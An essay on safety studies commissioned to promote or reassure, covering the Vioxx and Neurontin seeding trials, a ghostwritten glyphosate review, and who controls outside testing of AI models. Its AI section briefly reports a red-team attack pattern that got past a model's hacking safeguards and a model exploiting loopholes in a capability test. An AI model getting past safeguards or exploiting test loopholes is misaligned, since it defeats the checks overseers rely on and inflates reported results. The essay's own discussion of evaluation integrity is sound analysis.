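# Safety research used as marketing, and how to recognise evaluations commissioned to reassure

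## What separates a promotional study from a biased one

Makers of drugs, chemicals and software often pay for the studies that test whether their products are safe. Most of these studies inform regulators and the public to some degree and also help to sell the product. A *promotional study* is one whose question, design or reporting somebody chose mainly to sell a product or to reassure people about it, whatever its results. Such a study can mislead even if the researchers recruited real patients, measured them honestly and did the arithmetic correctly, because someone picked the question for its likely answer.

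Sometimes a study's result hardly matters to its sponsor. In a *seeding trial*, a drug company recruits hundreds of practising doctors to enrol a few patients each, although a handful of large medical centres could answer the same question more efficiently. The main purpose is to get those doctors used to prescribing the drug while the trial runs. Sox and Rennie (2008), in *Seeding Trials*, call this "marketing in the guise of science".

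### Fraud, unconscious bias and ordinary sponsorship

A promotional study can mislead without fraud, which means inventing or altering data. Suppose a company compares its painkiller with a rival's, but gives the rival drug at a dose too low to work well. The result is accurate for that dose, but readers who take it as a general comparison of the two drugs will be misled, and inspecting the raw data won't correct them. Matheson (2017), in *Marketing trials, marketing tricks*, calls this "hard-wired bias" and finds it in choices such as the comparison drug, the dosing schedule, the criteria for success and the coding of side effects. Matheson also wants the profession to treat commercial secrecy, spin and bias as seriously as falsification. Even if they are equally serious, it is useful to distinguish these practices from falsification, because checks that detect one will often miss the other.

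Unconscious bias is harder to tell apart from promotion. A scientist who believes in the new painkiller might choose the same feeble dose of the rival without noticing that it favours the new drug. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that, even without conscious intent, financial ties and commitments can affect what experts who test AI notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. The published article will look the same either way. The difference is why someone made the choice, and the evidence for that is in memos, emails and contracts, which outsiders seldom see unless a lawsuit forces their release. Without such documents, a reader has only *warning signs*, meaning visible features that are more common when a study is promotional but do not prove that it is.

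Ordinary industry-funded research is different again. A company seeking approval for a promising drug may lose billions if the decisive trial fails, and Matheson counts many such trials among the best that industry runs, with robust designs and objective reports. The sponsor badly wants a favourable result but has accepted a design that could produce an unfavourable one.

Authorship can be promotional too, by changing how much readers trust a study's numbers without altering them. *Ghostwriting* is substantial writing by someone not named as an author, often an employee or contractor of the sponsor. A *guest author* is a named author who did little of the work but lends it standing. Sox and Rennie describe academics who put their names to articles they did not write, about studies they neither designed nor funded, because doing so brings prestige with little effort or risk.

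### Marketing functions and marketing features

Researchers had tried to identify a subgroup of "marketing trials" in leading medical journals. Matheson replied that there is no distinct subgroup, because nearly every industry-funded trial serves some marketing purpose. Matheson therefore separates the question of whether a trial is promotional from the question of whether it is biased.

The *marketing functions* of a trial are its commercial uses. A trial produces data that the sales force can cite. It gives the company a reason to keep in touch with prominent specialists, who influence their colleagues, and with those specialists' hospitals. It brings the drug and its maker publicity and prestige at congresses and in journals, and it builds enthusiasm among the company's staff. Seeding is another marketing function.

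*Marketing-related features* are details of the study that someone has arranged to serve those uses. They can appear in the choice of question, which may be loaded or trivial, and in the design and analysis, as with the underdosed rival. They can also appear in the reporting, where a company may leave an unhelpful trial unpublished, delay its publication, dwell on the favourable outcomes, republish good news in secondary articles, or exaggerate the academics' part in the work and understate its own.

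Suppose two companies each want a trial their sales representatives can show to doctors. One compares its drug with the best competitor at the usual dose, counts heart attacks, and commits to publishing whatever it finds. The other picks a weak competitor, measures a blood marker instead of heart attacks, and publishes only the half of the results that flatters the drug. Both trials are meant for marketing, but only in the second did that purpose distort the design and reporting. Studies almost always help their sponsors commercially, so commercial benefit is nearly useless as a test for bias. It is more useful to ask which choices a disinterested researcher would have made differently.

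According to Matheson, seeding is the only one of these functions that necessarily harms the quality of the science. It works by spreading patients thinly over many doctors. Matheson notes that this pattern can also have innocent causes, since more sites can speed up recruitment and some countries require that their own nationals take part before they license a drug. Matheson worries more about trials that combine sound science with subtle spin, which makes the results "harder to evaluate, but easier to sell".

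### Is a trial bad because of its motive?

Sox edited *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and Rennie was a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*. *Annals* had published ADVANTAGE, a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, without knowing that the drug's maker ran the trial to promote it. Both editors had good reason to condemn bad motives, but in their editorial they wonder whether motive is the right thing to look at.

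Their argument starts from a case that nobody disputes. Take a trial with enough patients to detect a real difference, on an important question, where the patients are in *equipoise*, meaning that they have no good reason to prefer one treatment to the other. That is a good trial. It remains good even though the participating doctors will become familiar with a new drug and prescribe it more. Now keep the trial exactly as it is and change only the sponsor's main purpose, from finding out to selling. The patients run the same risks and the data answer the same question. If the trial has become bad, the motive alone must have made it so, and Sox and Rennie doubt that it can. Perhaps, they suggest, a trial is bad when its question lacks merit and good, despite its intent, when the question has merit. (Matheson's exception for seeding fits badly with this: in the imagined case the doctors are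 seeded and the science is fine.)

Sponsors asked about their intent will name a scientific purpose, which is difficult to disprove. However, an ethics committee can look up whether earlier trials have already answered the study's question.

If a company runs a sound trial purely for sales, the trial is bad when judged by motive but good when judged by merit. Matheson describes something close to this. Most of the blood-pressure drugs called angiotensin receptor blockers had long-term trials that addressed clinically relevant issues, and their makers also used these trials, while they were still running, to generate interest in the drugs. Merit seems the right test of the evidence, because a sponsor's hope of profit is no reason to discard a reliable answer about strokes.

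But judging a study only on its merits overlooks how it treats patients. Sox and Rennie write that seeding trials depend on deception, because few patients would enrol, and few committees would approve the trials, if they knew the purpose. Patients who agreed to take a risk for science, when the sponsor mainly wanted them to be prescribed its drug, have some grounds for complaint even if the data are good. The thought experiment also holds fixed the analysis, the wording and the decision whether to publish, but a real sponsor who wants sales will make those choices with sales in mind. The motive is therefore some evidence of how the sponsor will make them, before anyone can see the results.

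In the opposite case, a university group with no company money repeats a comparison that earlier trials had settled, because its members did not search the literature. Their motive is blameless, but their patients take risks for nothing, so the merit answer is clearly the better one here. The trial is not promotional either, so a pointless research question is not enough to show that a study was meant to sell something.

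Merit and motive both matter in assessing a study, but for different judgments. Merit bears on whether the study was worth doing and whether its data are worth using. The sponsor's motive bears on whether it dealt honestly with the people involved, and on how closely to examine the choices it made out of sight. Since a promotional study is defined by its motive, calling a study promotional is not a judgment about its data.

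### Who controls a test of an AI model

An AI developer tests a model, usually before release, for dangerous abilities, such as helping people develop biological weapons or break into computer networks. It also tests the strength of the model's *safeguards*, the filters and monitors meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls a single test or measurement an *evaluation*, and a broader judgement based on tests, documents and interviews an *assessment*. The developer describes the tests and safeguards in a *system card*, a report published with the model.

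*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. When the UK government's AI Security Institute red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. An *uplift study* compares how well people with and without AI help do a dangerous or difficult task.

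The result of a safety evaluation depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. A model working through a long task needs tools, a way to keep track of what it has done, and a budget of tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes. When the UK institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one set of hacking exercises, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a correct score that made the model look safer than it was. Weak elicitation is the closest thing in AI to underdosing the rival drug in a trial, except that the product tested below its full ability is the sponsor's own. OpenAI itself calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It can result from haste or a small budget as easily as from design.

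Sox and Rennie's merit test needs adjusting here because a model that is a few weeks old has no body of earlier trials. The closest equivalent to a settled question is a test the developer already has good reason to expect its model to pass.

The arrangements for testing differ mainly in who holds the levers.

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Complete | Developer | Developer decides, mostly through the system card |
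| Outside testers before release | Developer grants it, usually to a version of the model through a remote connection | Developer, unless the tester declines or has other funds | Often subject to the developer's review |
| Outsiders who test the released product | Whatever customers get, on the developer's terms of use | The tester or its funders | The tester |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, at the developer's invitation | No settled system | Evaluator reports; the extent of company control is in dispute |

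The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers' own staff carry out the usual assessments of capabilities and safeguards, while third parties supplement this work by confirming claims, adding independent methods or supplying missing expertise.

A *commissioned evaluation* is a test by an outside party whom the maker chose, paid or admitted on its own terms. Most outside testing before release is of this kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about the terms. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts class testers' own work product as OpenAI's confidential information and require OpenAI's written approval before testers publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that several testers published after review. It offers payment to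 all testers, though some decline it, and no payment depends on the result.

That last promise removes the crudest conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a subtler one, in which a tester who hopes for repeat business has reason to be lenient even when no contract requires it. They compare this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that was refused a top rating by one agency could take its securities to another. The comparison explains where the pressure comes from, but it isn't evidence that any AI tester has given in to it.

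A tester who refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for other resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over its resources, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. Among the twelve African evaluation projects it examines, those that controlled the design but not the resources were at most partially independent. Government testers and unpaid non-profits can be in a similar position, since they must ask the company for access to an unreleased model. Outsiders who wait for the public release avoid the approval clause, but they test late and often with less access. Philanthropy has paid for some outside assessment, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls that support unpredictable and insufficient.

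*Embedded evaluators*, the newest arrangement, are outsiders who work within an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. They can examine how the company monitors and restrains its models as well as how the models score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the company have a narrow *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove sensitive material from the public report. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that no finding is removed merely because it is unfavourable. Practice is still unsettled. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that tests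 AI models, would publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic.

### Reassurance and the advertisement of power

Safety research can promote an AI product by reassuring people about it. Reassured regulators may choose not to act, and a hospital or bank that feared a scandal may sign the contract. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly to foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards. That aim is legitimate when the trust is warranted, but it is also a marketing function in Matheson's sense.

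The other way to promote a product is to advertise its power. A report that a model can find serious flaws in software is both a warning to the software's maintainers and a recommendation to customers who want flaws found. Medicine has no close parallel, since a drug company gains nothing by showing that its drug is poisonous. The nearest item on Matheson's list is publicity and prestige for a product and its maker.

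A developer that wants to reassure has reason to make little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and then report a low score, while one that wants to impress has reason to push the model hard and count lucky or illegitimate successes. Counting such successes can inflate a result substantially. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that would take a person roughly 13 hours, then reported a corrected figure of about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a loophole in the test. A reader who suspects promotion therefore has to work out which impression would have helped the developer before judging whether the score might be too high or too low.

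## Two drug trials run to promote the drug: Vioxx and Neurontin

Merck and Parke-Davis each ran a drug trial whose purpose outsiders can come close to proving, because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over memos, slides and emails. Merck's trial, ADVANTAGE, began in 1999 and compared its new painkiller Vioxx with an older one. Parke-Davis had run its trial, STEPS, a few years earlier on patients taking its epilepsy drug Neurontin. Researchers who read the companies' files concluded that both were seeding trials, run to promote the drugs.

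### How seeding works

Family doctors rarely take part in drug trials. Checking whether each patient is eligible, explaining the study, obtaining consent and keeping records takes hours. The blog Science-Based Medicine notes that most practices lack the training and staff, and many can't spare the time. A company that wants hundreds of these doctors therefore asks each for only a few patients, handles the monitoring and paperwork itself, and pays for the doctor's time.

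Sox and Rennie's *Seeding Trials* describes how these trials influence the doctors who take part. The company flatters the doctor as an "opinion leader" and gives them the title of investigator. It pays one fee for advice about the drug and another for each patient who enrols. The doctor begins to feel some stake in the drug's success and starts to recommend it to patients and colleagues. In both ADVANTAGE and STEPS, the company also tracked the doctors' prescriptions to see whether they were prescribing more of the drug.

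When a trial is run to promote a drug, the number of doctors matters more than the number of patients. ADVANTAGE enrolled 5,557 patients through about 600 doctors, or roughly nine each. Twenty large hospitals could have enrolled the same number, at about 280 patients each, but only a few dozen specialists would have become familiar with Vioxx.

There is also a good scientific reason to recruit ordinary practices. Teaching hospitals have resources that most doctors lack, so a trial there may not show how a drug performs in everyday use. Science-Based Medicine condemns ADVANTAGE but accepts this reason, and adds that busy doctors need some inducement to take part. Honest trials may therefore use scattered sites and pay doctors fees. How the company chose the doctors and what it measured about them afterwards are stronger evidence of a trial's purpose.

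### The trial that *Annals* published

Merck's Vioxx was a COX-2 inhibitor, part of a new class of painkillers that their makers promoted as gentler on the stomach and gut than older drugs such as naproxen. Pfizer's rival, Celebrex, had reached the market first, and Merck fought hard for market share, as ABC7 New York reported in 2008.

ADVANTAGE stands for Assessment of Differences between Vioxx and Naproxen To Ascertain Gastrointestinal Tolerability and Effectiveness. According to NEJM Clinician, the investigators began enrolling people with osteoarthritis about two months before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx. They assigned 2,785 patients at random to Vioxx and 2,772 to naproxen. The 12-week trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

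The main measure was how many patients stopped taking their drug because of side effects in the gut, according to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief. In the naproxen group 8.1% stopped for this reason, against 5.9% in the Vioxx group, which is about one fewer patient for every 45 who took Vioxx instead of naproxen.

*Annals of Internal Medicine* published these results in 2003. Sox and Rennie recall that the journal's editors expected readers to be interested in how few patients stopped either drug and how small the difference was. Nobody had told the editors why Merck ran the trial. They learned the reason from a letter by David Egilman, a physician consulting for lawyers suing Merck, who had read employees' emails among the trial documents. In 2008 the journal published an analysis of those documents, along with the editorial in which Sox and Rennie described the journal's publication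 of a seeding trial.

Merck has since cited the original publication as a sign that the trial had scientific value. This carries some weight, because the editors saw value in the numbers and have not withdrawn that judgment. But the editors had only the article, and they couldn't tell from it who had picked the doctors or that Merck was counting prescriptions.

BioCentury's *Sacred vs. profane* accuses medical journals of a double standard because their editors criticise company-sponsored trials while their publishers earn money from drug advertising and from reprints of those trials.

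### What Merck wanted from the doctors

A team led by the psychiatrist Kevin Hill did the analysis. According to *Bad seed* (2008), an article in a newsletter for members of research ethics boards, the team had access to a database of about a million Merck documents while preparing an expert witness for the lawsuits. They searched it for terms such as "seeding trial" and "marketing", read the roughly 2,000 documents it returned, and judged about 100 of them relevant.

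In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) concluded from those documents that Merck's marketing division designed the trial to meet a marketing objective, and that the same division collected, analysed and distributed both the scientific and the marketing data. They also concluded that Merck hid the trial's marketing purpose from the patients, the doctors and the ethics boards that approved it.

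The most explicit document is a memo in which two Merck executives nominated the people behind ADVANTAGE for an internal marketing award. They wrote that the study was meant to bring about "product trial among a key physician group", so that Vioxx sales would grow sooner, and to gather data that mattered to those doctors. In marketing, "product trial" means getting customers to try a product. The executives explained that the study focused on primary care doctors because about 60% of prescriptions in this market came from primary care, while Merck's other Vioxx trials had concentrated on specialists.

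According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug maker Merck’s marketing project passed off as research, physicians say* (2008), Merck's sales and marketing staff nominated the 600 doctors, looking for those they could most easily influence and who could influence others. One of the study's goals, listed on an internal slide, was to let investigators gain experience with Vioxx before and during its launch. The study's timing helped with this because family doctors had practically no way to use the drug outside a trial until the FDA approved it.

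Health Imaging's *Vioxx ADVANTAGE trial revealed as a marketing scheme; docs prepped for media* reports that Merck and its public relations firm, Ogilvy, also trained investigators to deal with journalists and supplied a sample pitch letter. One of the launch objectives was "Announce ADVANTAGE at Approval".

Blinding makes it less obvious how the trial could have changed doctors' habits. A doctor who doesn't know which patients are taking Vioxx can't learn much about the drug by watching them. Any effect on the doctors probably came from the fees, the title, the contact with Merck and a general sense of familiarity with the drug.

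Merck thought that there was such an effect. The award memo, which Health Care Renewal's *Bad Seed* (2008) quotes at length, includes an analysis from six months after the launch, when the ADVANTAGE investigators were prescribing significantly more Vioxx than a control group of other prescribers. The trial may not explain all of that difference, because if the sales force nominated doctors who were already open to persuasion, some of them would have prescribed more Vioxx anyway. The analysis is still good evidence that Merck was trying to increase prescriptions, since the company would have had little reason to check them if it had only wanted to know about gut side effects.

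Choosing doctors this way can also harm the data. Hill and colleagues warn that doctors new to research may exercise less quality control. In a reply to Merck, Egilman (2008) alleges that some ADVANTAGE investigators faced accusations of fraud and that a court convicted at least one, but adds that Merck would not let the team cite the documents.

The consent forms explained the scientific objectives but did not mention the marketing division's role. Merck replied that it had properly disclosed the scientific purpose to everyone involved, and that people clearly understood its business interests. Patients presumably knew that a drug company hopes to sell drugs, but they could know that without knowing that Merck had chosen their doctor as a sales prospect.

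One reader of Health Care Renewal objected that researchers have always had private motives, such as earning a doctorate or a promotion, and that nobody lists these on a consent form. Lee Green, a physician, answered that a career benefit is secondary to the research, whereas selling Vioxx was the main reason for this trial, and that few people would have enrolled if they had known. Green's answer is persuasive if the documents establish that selling Vioxx was the main reason, which Merck disputes.

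The published article listed Jeffrey Lisse, a rheumatologist at the University of Arizona, as first author and named Merck employees among the other authors, but readers could not tell how little Lisse had contributed. "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial," Lisse told the *New York Times*. By Lisse's account, the company asked for help with the paper only after the study was over, then wrote the first draft and sent it over for editing. Lisse had no role in collecting or analysing the data. That makes Lisse a guest author, although one who did some editing. Health Care Renewal also calls the article ghostwritten, which is accurate only if the employees who drafted it were not listed as authors.

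### A largely redundant question

Merck was already running a larger trial of the same two drugs. In VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, those on Vioxx had about half as many serious gut injuries, but more heart attacks. The FDA had required Merck to conduct VIGOR before it could claim better gut safety on Vioxx's label. Hill and colleagues conclude that ADVANTAGE served little further purpose. Merck wasn't using it to seek approval for a new use of Vioxx, or to watch for side effects after approval.

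Jonathan Edelman, Merck's executive director for scientific affairs, answered that the trials were complementary. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism* (2008), he explains that VIGOR dealt with problems such as ulcers, while ADVANTAGE dealt with abdominal pain, heartburn and diarrhoea. These are milder but common reasons to stop taking a painkiller. ADVANTAGE also studied osteoarthritis patients in ordinary practices, and Merck described it as the first Vioxx trial to include patients who were taking aspirin.

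Egilman disputes the claim about aspirin and has the stronger argument. An earlier Merck trial, Study 058, allowed up to 325 mg of aspirin a day and lasted 30 weeks, while ADVANTAGE allowed up to 100 mg and lasted 12 weeks. Merck reported in its letter that aspirin made no difference to the gut results in ADVANTAGE. Egilman replies that ADVANTAGE was not designed to test this, and that Study 136, which was, found that Vioxx gave no gut protection to people on low-dose aspirin.

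The case is more balanced for the comparison with naproxen. Before ADVANTAGE began, Merck had compared Vioxx with three other painkillers in osteoarthritis, and with naproxen in other kinds of pain. But Egilman acknowledges that ADVANTAGE was the first trial to compare Vioxx with naproxen in osteoarthritis. VIGOR had not already settled the matter, although some critics imply that it had, because the two trials started at about the same time and VIGOR's results came out in 2000.

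So the question was partly redundant. Nobody had measured exactly this, but a well-informed doctor could have predicted the answer from related trials, and a better trial was on its way. Hill considers the science behind ADVANTAGE sound, though inferior to VIGOR's. A seeding trial can still address an important question, and Ross McKinney, then director of Duke University's bioethics centre, told ABC7 New York that ADVANTAGE was one that did.

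In April 2001 Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck Research Laboratories, complained by email that small marketing studies were "intellectually redundant" and "extremely dangerous". Edelman says that Scolnick was referring to the heart results from ADVANTAGE, not to the question the trial set out to answer. The email partly supports this reading, since Scolnick's stated fear was that such studies open up data to the FDA and so compromise the large, clinically meaningful trials. But "intellectually redundant" is hard to read as a remark about heart attacks, and Scolnick also wrote that the laboratories had opposed this kind of study from the start. However, he was writing after VIGOR's results came out, when the redundancy was plainer than in early 1999.

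### The disputed heart attacks

The 2003 article reported heart attacks in five patients on Vioxx and one on naproxen, and called the difference statistically insignificant. Egilman counts eight on Vioxx and one on naproxen.

The gap probably comes from three deaths. According to a *New York Times* investigation of April 2005, summarised in California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, a senior Merck scientist concluded in 2000 that Vioxx had probably caused the death of a 73-year-old woman in the trial. Alise Reicin, a vice president for clinical research, repeatedly asked for that conclusion to be changed "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck then gave the cause of death as unknown, both to the FDA and in the 2003 article. The article also did not report the deaths of two other participants as cardiac.

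The three extra cases matter. If the two drugs were equally risky, six heart attacks would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time by chance. Nine would split at least as unevenly as eight to one only about 4% of the time, which is below medicine's conventional 5% threshold. With so few events, neither figure proves much. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* tabulates a wider count of heart attacks, strokes and deaths in the trial, which came to 0.4% on Vioxx and 0.3% on naproxen, no clear difference. But VIGOR had already found a higher rate on Vioxx by the same measure, 1.1% against 0.5%, so a reader in 2003 would have wanted to see all nine heart attacks.

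Theodore Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, said the emails recorded a legitimate scientific debate about the woman's death and that the company had disclosed all its trial data to the FDA. Egilman says Merck left the ADVANTAGE results out of its application to change the label and handed them over only after repeated requests. Both statements could be accurate, because Mayer did not say when Merck disclosed the data. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after other research linked it to a doubled risk of heart attack and stroke.

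A trial that Merck ran to promote Vioxx produced evidence against the drug, whatever the truth about the woman's death. Random assignment and blinding worked as intended, and the dispute is about what the company did with the results.

### How much of the case against Merck survives

In an open letter to the journal, quoted in Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*, Merck called ADVANTAGE "a double-blind, randomized, controlled clinical trial with a legitimate scientific purpose". The description of the method is correct, and Hill's team doesn't dispute it. Merck also attacked the critics in the letter. All four had been paid to consult for people suing Merck, and a company spokesman accused them of picking documents that suited their thesis.

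The authors disclosed this consulting work. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, funded the later research. Egilman adds that none of them had worked for a share of the winnings, and Sox did not think the consulting was likely to have biased them. Still, people who have spent months building a case against a company may well read its memos in the least favourable way.

The selection of documents is a more serious problem than Hill and colleagues' motives. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted papers on whether Merck had failed to warn patients, and the team then searched the papers the lawyers had obtained for words like "marketing". That method is much better suited to finding marketing plans than scientists' arguments about a protocol. Hill and colleagues concede that their account is incomplete and may not apply to other companies. They found no records of discussions between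 Merck's marketing and research divisions, and the editors say the files held few details of how the marketers carried out the trial.

Edelman offered innocent explanations for the main evidence in *Bad seed*. The award memo praised marketing staff for making good use of other people's research. The employee who wrote that ADVANTAGE might be a seeding study, "but let's not call it that in our internal documents", worked in public affairs and didn't understand the term. The target was six patients per doctor, but the number in practice was nearly ten, which Edelman called fairly typical of trials with many sites. The heads of clinical research, biostatistics and regulatory affairs had all approved the study.

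Some of these answers are better than others. One employee's loose use of a word proves little, and nine or ten patients per doctor is not in itself suspicious. The reading of the award memo is harder to accept, because the memo lists faster uptake of Vioxx as an objective of the trial, not as a later use of the data. A slide from another Merck presentation, which Science-Based Medicine reproduces, describes marketing's role as designing the protocol, selecting sites, analysing the data and preparing the publications, but it doesn't establish that the marketers did these things.

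Edelman also insisted that the medical and scientific affairs department, not the marketing department, had run ADVANTAGE. Both departments belonged to the US Human Health division, which Egilman describes as Merck's marketing arm. When a lawyer asked David Anstice, the division's president, whether marketing had initiated and conducted the study, he answered under oath, "Yes, by doctors in marketing." The dispute is therefore partly about labels, since the physicians who ran the trial worked in a division that sold drugs.

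The two sides also apply different tests. Edelman calls a trial a seeding trial only if its main reason is strictly commercial and it has no scientific benefit. That definition clearly excludes ADVANTAGE, but it would also exclude nearly any competent trial. Hill and colleagues ask whether a study *primarily* serves marketing, and on that question the evidence favours them. It shows that Merck wanted prescriptions from its investigators, checked whether it was getting them, told neither the patients nor the journal about this purpose, and drafted the article before its first author saw it. These findings rest on Merck's own memos and on Lisse's account, so they hold regardless of who paid the people who found them. Merck could also have released any of its remaining files that contradicted these findings. In 2008 Egilman wrote that it had produced none and was blocking the release of more.

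The documents do not establish the critics' claim that marketers, rather than Merck's physicians and statisticians, controlled the analysis. The critics' phrase "little scientific merit" is also too harsh for a trial that made a new comparison competently. Files from one company's lawsuits cannot show how common such trials are.

### STEPS

Parke-Davis ran the STEPS trial (Study of Neurontin: Titrate to Effect, Profile of Safety) in the mid-1990s. Titrating a drug means raising the dose gradually until it works or the side effects become too much. The FDA had already approved Neurontin as an additional treatment for partial seizures, which begin in one part of the brain. The company recruited 772 doctors and 2,759 patients, fewer than four patients per doctor. The doctors gave 900 to 3,600 mg of Neurontin a day to people whose seizures other drugs had not fully controlled.

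STEPS had no control group, and everyone knew what the patients were taking. This is a serious weakness in an epilepsy study because seizure frequency varies. People tend to join a trial when their seizures are bad, and some would have improved anyway, so nobody could say how much of any improvement was due to Neurontin. The trial could give some idea of how well patients tolerated higher doses, and it admitted a wider range of patients than earlier trials had, which is a reasonable aim after approval. But one ethics board rejected the study twice, judging its entry criteria and outcome measures too vague to support any scientific conclusion.

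In 2011, Samuel Krumholz, Egilman and Joseph Ross published an account of the internal documents. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* summarises their findings (gabapentin is Neurontin's generic name). Parke-Davis sought doctors with little or no experience of trials and gave them too little training. Its sales representatives recorded data on individual patients. They also sat in on patients' appointments, supposedly to observe the doctor, where they promoted Neurontin and discouraged the use of competing drugs, particularly lamotrigine.

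Parke-Davis studied the trial's effect on doctors' prescribing more carefully than its effect on patients. Its marketing department monitored each investigator's prescribing without telling the doctors or their patients. After the doctors attended an introductory briefing, their prescriptions of Neurontin rose by 38% and the average dose by 10%. Although the trial had no control group for its clinical results, the company compared the investigators with neurologists who were not taking part, and found an increase only among the investigators.

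The doctors were not assigned at random, and those who accepted the invitation may already have been starting to favour Neurontin, so the 38% isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of the briefing or the trial. Even so, these doctors prescribed more than they had before, while their colleagues did not, which is better evidence than Merck's comparison at a single point in time.

The company also stood to gain from higher doses, which increase sales without adding patients. A trial that has doctors raise the dose step by step gives them practice in prescribing more. *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, in Psychiatric News, describes a June 1996 memo in which the company's epilepsy marketing team reported that investigators were increasing both Neurontin's share of their prescriptions and their use of 400 mg capsules.

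Parke-Davis did these analyses before it had released any clinical results, so the doctors can't have been responding to the trial's published findings. Several of the company's strategic plans likewise named the trial itself, rather than its expected findings, as a key marketing tool. Two articles eventually appeared in the journals *Epilepsia* and *Seizure*, both generally favourable to the drug. As in ADVANTAGE, the consent form described a study of safety and tolerability and did not mention marketing.

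STEPS was one part of a wider campaign for Neurontin. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that Parke-Davis hired two medical communication companies to produce journal articles about uses the FDA had not approved, and paid doctors to work with the companies' ghostwriters. Researchers traced seven published articles to one of these companies; four reached favourable conclusions and three were neutral. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, Parke-Davis's parent company, pleaded guilty to illegally marketing Neurontin for unapproved uses. STEPS tested the drug on the kind of patients it was approved for, so the plea does not establish the trial's purpose.

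The evidence on STEPS has the same limits as the evidence on Merck. It also came from litigation, and MDedge reports that Krumholz and Egilman were paid consultants, and Ross an unpaid consultant, to people suing Pfizer, which now owns Parke-Davis. Egilman and Ross had also worked on the ADVANTAGE paper, so these two detailed accounts of seeding trials do not come from independent teams. Pfizer's reply was shorter than Merck's. A spokesman said that Neurontin was an important medicine backed by decades of research, but did not address the allegations about the trial.

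### What a reviewer could have caught

The weakness of STEPS was visible in its protocol. A reviewer who knew nothing about Parke-Davis's plans could have asked what a trial without a comparison group was likely to establish, and why it needed 772 doctors. One ethics board asked similar questions and refused to approve the trial. Its members didn't have to decide whether the company was sincere, because the design was inadequate whatever the company's motives.

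ADVANTAGE would have passed the same inspection. It was randomised and blinded, compared Vioxx with a standard rival drug, and enrolled thousands of patients. To object, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the protocol to what Merck's other trials had found or were about to find. Even then, Merck's answer about heartburn and family practice was not absurd. The commercial purpose lay in how Merck chose doctors and tracked prescriptions, which doesn't affect whether the calculations are correct.

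A well-designed study can therefore still be promotional, and good design can make it more useful to its sponsor, because a company gains more from a result that a respected journal will print than from one that a careful reader would dismiss. Nor does a weak design prove that a study is promotional. Many honest researchers run small, uncontrolled studies because they lack the money for better ones. The design of STEPS alone would not have shown that Parke-Davis wanted to sell more capsules. The evidence for that was in the company's own records of what it had counted.

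## A company-drafted safety review of glyphosate

ADVANTAGE and STEPS both produced new data about patients, but a company can also reassure people with an article that contains none. A *review article* summarises the existing studies on a question and gives an overall conclusion. Busy regulators, doctors and journalists often rely on the review instead of reading the studies.

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, and its active ingredient, glyphosate. In *Safety evaluation and risk assessment of the herbicide Roundup*, Williams, Kroes and Munro (2000) wrote that regulators had found no cause for concern, but that a comprehensive assessment was needed because people kept raising questions. None of the three was employed by Monsanto. Gary Williams was a pathologist at New York Medical College, Robert Kroes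 a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht, and Ian Munro a toxicologist at Cantox, a Canadian consulting firm.

The 49-page review covers cancer, reproduction, development, hormones and how much glyphosate people are exposed to. It concludes that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use. According to Nestle (2026) on the blog Food Politics, the only harm it acknowledged was eye irritation.

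The review's conclusion about cancer rested on studies that Monsanto had never published. Manufacturers do much of the safety testing of pesticides, so this isn't sinister in itself. But most readers couldn't check these studies and had to trust the three authors' account of them.

### Monsanto's part in the writing

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Thousands of people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, later sued Monsanto. From 2017, courts released emails that the company had handed over.

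The best-known email is by William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist who was planning the company's response to IARC a month before the classification. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reproduces it. Heydens suggested recruiting outside scientists but saving money by having Monsanto's staff write the text, so that the outsiders "would just edit & sign their names". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

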